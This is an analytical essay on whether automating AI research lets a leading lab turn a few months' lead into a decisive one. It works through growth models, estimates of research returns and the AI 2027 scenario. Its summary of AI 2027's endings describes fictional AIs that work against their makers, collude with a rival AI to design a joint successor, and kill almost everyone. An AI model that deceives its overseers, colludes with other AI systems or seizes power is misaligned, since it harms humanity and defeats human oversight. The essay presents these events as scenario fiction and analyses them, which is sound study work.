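# Can automated AI research turn a small lead into a decisive one?

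## What does it mean for an AI lead to be amplified?

Lead amplification is the hypothesis that a small lead in AI grows until it is decisive once the leader's models do much of the work of building the next models. The leader is the frontier lab (or, on a larger scale, the country) with the most capable AI at a given time, and any rival behind it is a follower. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The leader is usually a few months ahead, which would be a modest commercial advantage in most industries.

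### Where AI progress comes from

Labs improve their models by using more compute, the computing power that goes into training models, running them and carrying out experiments. They also make software progress, which means finding better algorithms, data and methods that get more capability from the same compute. According to estimates collected in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better training algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to roughly a third each year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of more than tenfold a year in "effective compute", the raw computation that a lab would have needed for the same result without the new algorithms. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after the main training run, such as teaching a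 model to use tools, add perhaps another factor of three.

These figures are rough. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval on compute growth runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Taken at face value, they put the yearly gain from software at about ninefold and the gain from compute at 4.5-fold, so software accounts for around three-fifths of the total on a logarithmic scale. That share matters because AI can speed up software progress quickly. More compute requires chip factories, data centres and power plants, whereas software progress comes from research, much of which is work at a computer. Research also uses compute for experiments, and much of the later dispute is about this. In the extreme case, usually called a software intelligence explosion, AI improves software so fast that progress keeps accelerating with little or no growth in compute.

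Some research tasks are easier to hand over to AI than others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of people from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society, divides the work between two jobs. Research engineers write and debug the code for experiments and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the work much more finely in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and over sixty tasks. Each task has a score from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement).

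To analyze lead amplification, it is mostly enough to divide AI research into coding, running experiments and choosing experiments. AI has advanced on these in roughly that order. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote most of its code and could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. They were still clearly weaker at choosing goals, though improving. Skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results is called research taste, and people who disagree about automated research often disagree about how much it matters. Anthropic argues that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, a lab could speed up a great deal while people still chose its research directions.

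### The four claims

Lead amplification is a chain of four claims:

1. The leader's AI speeds up the leader's research.
2. The speedup feeds on itself, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further.
3. Followers do not get the same speedup in time.
4. The resulting gap gives the leader decisive power.

The standard measure of the speedup from AI is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 2, a lab makes two years of software progress in one. Some acceleration is already visible. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That figure is not a progress multiplier, because it compares Anthropic's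 pace with the previous year's rather than with its pace without AI. Work that AI does not speed up could keep the multiplier low. If coding takes half of all research time and AI reduces that time to nothing, research goes only twice as fast. Anthropic ran into this limit, known as Amdahl's law, when its engineers began to produce far more code and human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

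Even a large multiplier might not be self-reinforcing. A common model is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is the pace at which it improves, k is a constant, and r represents the returns to research. If r equals 1, software improves by the same percentage each year. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential. If r is below 1, better AI still helps, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so each doubling takes longer. Participants at the CSET workshop could not settle which case applies. Toner and colleagues found that those with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to high degrees of automation and the other expecting slower progress with an early plateau. Toner and colleagues also warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement,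 since each camp holds different assumptions about how AI research works.

The claim about followers depends mostly on the speed of diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge through papers, staff, products, imitation or theft. Labs often use a new model for their own research before they release it, as Toner and colleagues note, which gives the leader a head start with every generation. They add that faster research may widen the gap between the systems inside labs and those available to the public. But if followers reach the same multiplier a few months later, before the leader has pulled away, everyone's research accelerates and no one gains a decisive lead.

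The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A lab could be far ahead on every test of capability and still lack this advantage because it depends on chips that others make and on a government that can shut it down.

Because each claim builds on the earlier ones, moderate confidence in each leaves limited confidence in the whole. For example, someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the full chain a 24% chance. This illustrative calculation is a useful check on a story such as AI 2027, the 2025 scenario that made the idea widely known, because each step can seem plausible as one reads it.

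### Three ways to measure a lead

"Six months ahead" can mean several things. Suppose the follower scores 100 on a capability scale today and is gaining 2 points a month. The leader passed 100 six months ago and has gained 3 points a month since, so it now scores 118.

The calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability, which in this example is six months. The capability gap is the current difference between them on a stated scale, here 18 points. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level, which is nine months at 2 points a month. If the follower learns how the leader did it and speeds up to 6 points a month, the catch-up time drops to three months, but today's lag and gap don't change.

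A measure of the gap is also only as good as the scale it uses. One common choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into a single capability score per model. Another is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve science problems, among other things. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses trends in both and points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two labs could therefore have similar losses but very different ECI scores.

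### From Good to the labs' plans

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the feedback loop in 1965 in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence ..." Good wrote, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Competition between the machines' builders plays no part in his argument, which is about machines overtaking people.

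In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered competition between projects, asking whether one could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He compared the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it, with the lag between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the lag is several months, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If the takeoff lasts decades, a follower a year or two behind goes through it at the same time as the leader, as do many others. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

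That middle case is closest to lead amplification, and Bostrom illustrated it with an example. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from the human baseline to the point where the AI itself contributes most of the further improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence in month twelve. A follower six months behind doesn't reach the point where its own AI contributes most of the improvement until month fifteen. So a lead shorter than the takeoff can still be decisive, provided the last stretch is the fastest.

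In 2014 this was a thought experiment. By 2026 several labs had said publicly that they were automating their own research or trying to. OpenAI has the most definite timetable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream in October 2025 that an "intern-level" research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first target. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher due in 2028 could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), so the main difference between the two is who chooses the experiments. OpenAI wants this system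 to work under human supervision, and says that rapid recursive self-improvement ("RSI") is not necessarily an outcome to pursue.

Comparisons between labs tend to go wrong over recursive self-improvement (RSI) because companies define it differently. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) pointed out that some companies count any contribution of AI to model improvement, while others count only the fully autonomous kind. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That process was AI helping scientists to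 design, train and debug the next models, so his statement is compatible with Anthropic's.

While OpenAI has offered a target, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has offered a forecast, putting the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60% in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and Kaplan writes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Elon Musk sounded less troubled about xAI's Grok models. ABC News reported that he told listeners in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop".

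All of this is decent evidence that the labs expect AI to speed up their research, but much weaker evidence that one of them will get far ahead of the others, since they are all trying to speed up research this way at about the same time.

### The expectation that leads erode

Many people who study technology would presume the opposite, that leads shrink because followers imitate. A follower can avoid dead ends that the pioneer explored, because it knows that the technology is possible and often roughly how it works. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own in August 1949. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later.

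Industrial data also suggest that imitation helps followers catch up, though it still takes substantial time and money. "Imitation Costs and Patents" (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) looked at 48 new products and found that imitating one cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. An imitator that needs seven months to repeat what took the leader ten will gain on a leader that keeps a steady pace. But if the leader's research now runs at more than about 1.4 times its earlier pace (ten divided by seven), the imitator falls further behind unless its own work speeds up too. The historical pattern therefore does not strictly contradict lead amplification, because imitation could close gaps for years and then stop closing them if the leader sped up enough.

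The labs act as though imitation is a serious force. Anthropic argues that if one lab paused alone, the main effect would be to change which lab is ahead, which makes sense only if the followers are close. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

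## How can a lead of a few months become a large gap in capability?

Suppose two labs follow exactly the same path, one L months behind the other. They share no ideas, staff or code, and neither reacts to the other. In L months, the follower will be able to do whatever the leader can do today. Real labs are far less isolated, but the simplification shows how growth alone affects a lead.

If A(t) is the leader's level of AI software at time t and the follower is L months behind, the follower's level is A(t − L). The capability gap is therefore whatever the leader has gained in the last L months. It stays the same if the leader improves at a steady pace and widens if the leader speeds up.

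### The same lag on different curves

When r = 1, the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r has the solution A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. A follower whose progress is a time L behind the leader's is at A₀e^(k(t − L)). The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is e^(kL), which does not depend on the date. If software doubles every 4.5 months, a three-month lead keeps the leader's software about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. The absolute difference keeps growing, but only because both levels do.

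Now take r = 2, so that dA/dt = kA². Dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives 1/A = k(t\* − t), where t\* is a constant that depends on where the leader started. Hence A(t) = 1/(k(t\* − t)). As t gets close to t\*, the denominator shrinks towards zero and A shoots up towards infinity, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at t\*. The follower is on the same curve L months later, at 1/(k(t\* − t + L)). The ratio of leader to follower is

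(t\* − t + L)/(t\* − t).

With a lag of three months, the ratio is 15/12, or 1.25, twelve months before t\*. It rises to 6/3, or 2, three months before t\* and 4/1, or 4, one month before. For any other r above 1, the same steps give this ratio raised to the power 1/(r − 1). The table also includes r = 1.39, which comes from recent estimates of the returns to AI research.

| Months before t\* | Calendar lag | Leader/follower ratio, r = 2 | Leader/follower ratio, r = 1.39 |
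|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 months | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3 months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3 months | 2 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 3 months | 4 | 35 |

The lower r gives the larger gaps because the columns count back from t\*, and the curve with the lower r takes longer to get there. Suppose the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months. At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and t\* is nine months away. At r = 1.39, each doubling takes 76% as long, and t\* is 19 months away.

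The calendar lag is three months in every row, and so is the catch-up time, because the follower is on the same curve. Only the capability gap changes. A steady calendar lag is therefore not evidence against lead amplification, since the lag would also be steady if leads were being amplified.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same argument to national economies. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) If the United States and Britain both grow exponentially at the same rate, an eightfold difference in output stays eightfold. If both follow the r = 2 curve, the larger economy grows faster and its share of the total approaches 100%. The essay treats technological diffusion as one of the most serious objections. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only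 with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology, for instance by extending export controls on AI chips.

### What would lengthen the lag

The calendar lag grows only if the leader has a higher k than the follower, so that it improves faster even at the same level of software. Suppose its k is 20% higher. At r = 1, the leader covers in ten months what takes the follower twelve, so the lag grows by two months a year. This advantage matters more when growth is accelerating. At r = 2, a lag of three months one year before the leader's t\* grows to six months by t\*, and the ratio one month before t\* is 5.8, compared with 4 if both had the same k.

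A lab can gain such an advantage by having more compute, which lets it run more AI researchers and more experiments. It can also do better research than a lab with equally good models if its staff choose better projects or waste less time on broken code and bad data.

Secrecy lengthens the lag, without speeding up the leader, if the follower had been relying on the leader's papers, products or former employees and now has to work things out alone. The isolated example already has perfect secrecy, so models in which followers learn from the leader generally give smaller gaps.

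Luck can also lengthen or shorten the lag. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the growth equation in which improvements arrive at random times, but more often as software gets better. It sets r at about 1.39 and starts from a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. If each improvement adds 1% to software, the date of the asymptote is quite predictable, falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement doubles software, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

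A follower might start the same process three months late, with its own independent luck. A rough calculation from those ranges suggests that it would almost never reach the asymptote first if improvements are small, but would do so more than a third of the time if they are large. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts, but on those numbers a three-month lead is secure only if progress comes in many small steps.

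### Where the exponent comes from

So far r has been an arbitrary number. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI governance initiative, shows how to derive it from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). The equation is due to Charles Jones, who published it in 1995:

dA/dt = δE^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, E is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

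The exponent λ represents duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much, because some of them pursue the same idea or wait for each other's results. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of large gains that AI researchers could make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

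With a fixed number of human researchers, this equation gives growth that slows down. The feedback enters when AI does the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the compute available to run it, so that research labour is E = CA. A lab that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

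This is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, then each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling multiplies it by 0.93, and growth slowly loses speed. The formula for k also shows what extra compute is worth. At λ = 0.8, a lab with twice the compute improves its software about 1.7 times as fast at the same level of A. (The equation leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could be a serious bottleneck.)

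A measures efficiency here, so a ratio of 4 means the leader could run four times as many AI researchers as the follower on the same compute, not that its AI is four times as intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since a lab could also use its AI researchers to make AI more capable.

There is no agreed way to put numbers on intelligence, and whether a gap appears to widen depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where the best programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Two programs a fixed number of years apart would have a constant gap in Elo points and a constant ratio of odds, but the difference between their odds would keep growing.

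### How large is r?

Several of the main sources use r for the ratio λ/β rather than for the exponent in the growth equation. The ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ratio and the exponent both pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they can be quite different.

The best-known estimate of how much progress the feedback could produce comes from another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). It simulates what happens after a lab fully automates its research while its compute stays constant. Full automation here means AI that could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

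| Total AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These years include progress from both compute and software, but the simulated gains come from software alone. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

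Their median for λ/β is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They doubled this figure because more efficient training also allows more capable models, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because the easiest gains would be gone by the time AI took over the research. Each step is reasonable, but a different judgement at any of them could bring the estimate below 1.

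Davidson and Houlden's median estimates correspond to an exponent of only about 1.05. They assume that labour accounts for half of software progress and experiments for the other half, which halves the effect of additional AI researchers. Even at the most explosive end of their ranges, the exponent starts at about 1.43. They also assume that returns decline as software approaches a ceiling, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above its level at full automation. The r = 2 curve therefore illustrates the mechanism, but it is far more explosive than anything they consider likely.

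Progress in their simulations can be large even when r is barely above 1, because much of it comes from the initial jump in speed. They estimate that full automation would at once make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. A jump like this can widen a lead without any further acceleration. Before the jump, in their units, software doubles about every three months, so a leader three months ahead has twice the follower's level. The leader then automates its research, and its software doubles eight times in the three months before the follower automates too. By then the leader's software is 256 times as good as the follower's, and if r is exactly 1 the ratio stays there. In reality AI would speed up research gradually before full automation, so the gap would open over a longer period. It would still end up about as large if both labs went through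 the same speedup three months apart.

This weakens the link between lead amplification and a software intelligence explosion. The hypothesis requires the leader to go through a large speedup before the follower does, and r above 1 is only one way that can happen.

Newer estimates of the returns are somewhat higher, but no more certain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates of λ/β for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. At that value, and with no other bottlenecks, the pace of software progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take around five weeks.

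The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is the opposite of duplicated effort, and both Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, r would be about 1.28 and the tenfold increase would take about 23 months rather than 17. That change is modest, so the quality of the data is a bigger concern. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly throughout the period behind the estimates, and some apparent software progress may have depended on it, which would make the true returns lower than estimated. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make the true returns higher. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the estimates for Epoch AI, warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than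 most people realise.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, instead separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Both are needed, because without capability gains the tasks that still need people limit progress, and without efficiency gains a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. The returns to each must therefore exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, which is close to even odds.

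### Ord's objection: every cycle takes time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Labs work in cycles, in which they find a better method, train a model with it, test the model and use it to help find the next method. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, and argues that whether growth has a vertical asymptote depends mainly on how quickly this time shrinks.

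Ord argues that a finite number of cycles, each with a finite gain, leaves A finite. For A to reach infinity by some date, a lab would have to complete infinitely many cycles before then. That is possible only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total. He calls this requirement the Zeno condition.

In a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, it takes one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on, so the entire infinite series of doublings takes four years. If the cycles instead last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit. There is then no asymptote, meaning no date at which capability becomes infinite, however much each cycle contributes. The size of the gains matters far less than how quickly the cycles shorten. Even tiny,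 shrinking gains can produce an asymptote if their sum would grow without limit and the cycles shorten fast enough.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. A new chipmaking technology takes decades to develop, and a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Training is the obvious obstacle to shortening the most important cycles. Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more.

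The standard reply is that better software also shortens training. Eth and Davidson suggest in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that efficiency gains could progressively speed up both training runs and experiments. A lab would then use some of its progress to train faster instead of to build better models. When Davidson and Houlden added this tradeoff to their simulation, none of the probabilities in the table changed by more than two percentage points.

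Forethought's note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concluded that retraining would not stop the acceleration, but found a larger delay. In its spreadsheet model, the explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. The delay is larger because the model starts with long training runs, while the note's theoretical analysis assumes that runs have already become short.

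These replies show that progress could accelerate for a good while despite retraining, but not that cycles could become arbitrarily short. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson do not suggest this. The practical disagreement is about how short a cycle can get, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

### What generation time does to the gap

Without an asymptote, the gap between leader and follower is finite at every date, but it can still become enormous. Li and colleagues proved that if each improvement takes any fixed time to deploy, so that AI researchers always run on software that is out of date by that much, there is no asymptote, whatever the value of r. With a delay of three months and λ/β at 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so A is squared in that time, and so is the ratio between leader and follower. If the leader is 10 times ahead at that stage,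 it is 100 times ahead about six months later and 10,000 times ahead after about a year, with the calendar lag still at three months.

Growth is much slower if each cycle improves software by a constant percentage and the generation time stops falling at some minimum, which Ord finds quite plausible. The gap then depends on how many cycles fit into the lead, not just on its length in months. Suppose that each cycle doubles the level of software and that cycles get no shorter than one month. A leader three months ahead is three cycles ahead, so its software settles at 8 times the follower's level. If the minimum were a week, the same lead would be about 13 cycles and the ratio would be around 8,000.

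Ord expects that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But he doesn't expect the gap to widen forever, because growth would pass through several phases. At first, progress is exponential at human speed, and the ratio between the labs' capabilities is small and constant. The ratio rises as AI shortens the research cycles. Once the cycles can get no shorter, growth is exponential again at a much faster rate, and the ratio is large but constant. Finally, the leader's software approaches some ceiling and improves more slowly, and the follower, on the same curve, reaches the same level a few months later.

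## How does AI 2027 get from a small lead to superintelligence within a year?

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of AI overtaking people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four colleagues. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the world's best models, its unnamed American rivals, and DeepCent, the leading lab in China. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, although their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the changes the story places in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

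### How far apart the labs are

In late 2025 OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other companies. It concentrates on models that are good at AI research, and by early 2026 its software progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. Rivals release several public models that match or beat OpenBrain's previous release. DeepCent, which is short of chips, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

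In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its software progress. It stops selling its best models and keeps Agent-2 in-house, officially because the model is dangerous but mainly to concentrate on its own research. Agent-3 follows in March and takes over all the coding, and by June software progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI. In July the American rivals release models that approach Agent-2, so they are still roughly six months behind. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that easily beats the rivals' models.

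DeepCent gets around OpenBrain's secrecy by theft. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all another lab needs to run a copy. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, with a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain reached in June. OpenBrain's multiplier is now 25. DeepCent still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has about 10% of the world's AI compute against OpenBrain's 20%. That same month the United States catches the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain, so DeepCent has to train its own models from then on.

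In AI 2027, OpenBrain's lead in months hardly grows. The American rivals stay about as far behind as they were, and DeepCent goes from six months behind to two, then to three in November. The capability gap still grows as OpenBrain's research accelerates, although the theft partly offsets this.

The scenario also depends on one company being clearly ahead. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's main writers said that a closer race would probably shrink the gap between OpenBrain's internal models and those the public can use. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a follow-up from early 2026 written with the AI Futures Project team, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. OpenBrain pulls further ahead over the summer of 2027, but it loses the lead in the autumn, when the government shuts down its best model and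 sells most of its compute to a competitor.

### How the lead decides both endings

In October 2027 a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide what to do about Agent-4. The model, already better at AI research than any human, appears to be working against its makers. The safety team wants to stop using it. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead.

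In the race ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote first as the outcome it found most plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain's narrow lead is a reason to race in October. By November the lead has grown slightly, to three months, and China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders argue that there is no reason to stop while they are winning.

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, becomes superintelligent. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent's AI, is mildly superhuman in early 2028, which is enough for it to bargain with Agent-5. Neither AI shares its makers' goals, and the two agree to replace themselves with a joint successor that serves them both. That successor kills almost everyone in 2030. OpenBrain's lead helps bring about the disaster but never gives the company control over DeepCent, or even over its own AI.

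In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain uses its lead to work on safety. It shuts down Agent-4, which had a multiplier of 70, and trains a more transparent model with a multiplier of only 20. By December DeepCent has caught up, about as quickly as one would expect from a two-month lag.

OpenBrain regains its lead by getting more compute. The President effectively closes the five largest trailing American projects and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. That is five times China's share, and DeepCent can't compensate with brilliant human researchers because AIs now do all of the AI research in both countries. American cyberattacks, and China's precautions against them, also slow DeepCent by about 25% and later 40%, according to notes that the AI Futures Project added to the scenario. In February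 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. Superintelligence arrives in April, four months later than in the race ending, and this time OpenBrain's AI has the goals its makers intended. It also strikes a deal with DeepCent's AI, but it gets most of the resources of space because its side is more powerful.

In this ending, the lead therefore matters mostly because OpenBrain can lose that much time without falling behind. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending in which making the AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find one with realistic geopolitics.

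### Four milestones and the work between them

AI 2027 takes its timeline from a separate forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that in March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can do all of its coding, and estimates how long the rest of the path to superintelligence would take. It defines four milestones.

- A **superhuman coder** does all the coding in AI research. With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many of these AI coders as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best human coder.
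- A **superhuman AI researcher** meets the same standard for the whole job, including research taste.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is far better than the best human researcher. On a logarithmic scale, it is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the company's median one. If the best were worth three median researchers, it would be worth nine of the best.
- **Artificial superintelligence** passes a similar test against the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

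For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to get there without help from the AI they already have. They hold the number of researchers and the amount of compute fixed, and allow no training run larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder. They then convert this human-only time into calendar time using their multipliers, which they base on rough breakdowns of research work and small surveys of researchers.

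| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) | Median forecast date | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

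The agreement between the last two columns is not independent support for the story. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast helped the team place the milestones but mainly explained their reasoning, since moving the whole plot by a year would have been a lot of work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 4 years by considering what the first superhuman coder might lack. They give a 15% chance that it lacks nothing and is already a superhuman researcher. They give a 25% chance that it needs new kinds of training that use no more compute than before, which people would take about two years to develop. They split the remaining 60% evenly between needing training that uses much more compute and needing new science, either of which would take about five years. All of these numbers are intuitive judgements.

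The 19 years come from a model of diminishing returns. The starting assumptions are that labs have done ten years' worth of research by the time AI can replace the median researcher at the company, and that people would need five more years to build a superhuman AI researcher. Those five years would increase the total research done 1.5-fold, from 10 years' worth to 15. The next milestone is defined as twice as far away, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold two more times, from 15 to about 34, which would take people another 19 years. If the first step took ten years, the same calculation would give 60 years.

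For the last step, AI 2027 guesses that superintelligence is about one and a half jumps of that size beyond the superintelligent researcher. Its simulation gives a median of 95 years for people to take this step without AI. The times lengthen from step to step to allow for ideas getting harder to find, so a multiplier of 2,000 means that progress is 2,000 times as fast as people would manage at the same late stage, not 2,000 times as fast as it was in 2024.

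These human-only times depend on unusually optimistic returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the times imply a ratio λ/β of about 4, compared with the median of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. They think such low estimates give too little weight to improvements that make possible what older methods might never have achieved at any scale. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best programs.

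That is a reasonable argument for using a value above 1.2, but it doesn't show that 4 is right. Putting 1.2 into their diminishing-returns model raises the 19 years to roughly 520, so even at their own multipliers, that step would take about eight years rather than a few months. Lifland called the human-only times the biggest weakness of the method.

### How years become months

Four years of work at 5 times human speed would take 0.8 years. But the multiplier rises to 25 along the way, so the true figure must be lower. If the multiplier rises smoothly from a to b over P human-only years, then after p of those years it is a(b/a)^(p/P). Each small piece of progress takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point, and adding up all the pieces gives

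calendar time = P(1/a − 1/b)/ln(b/a).

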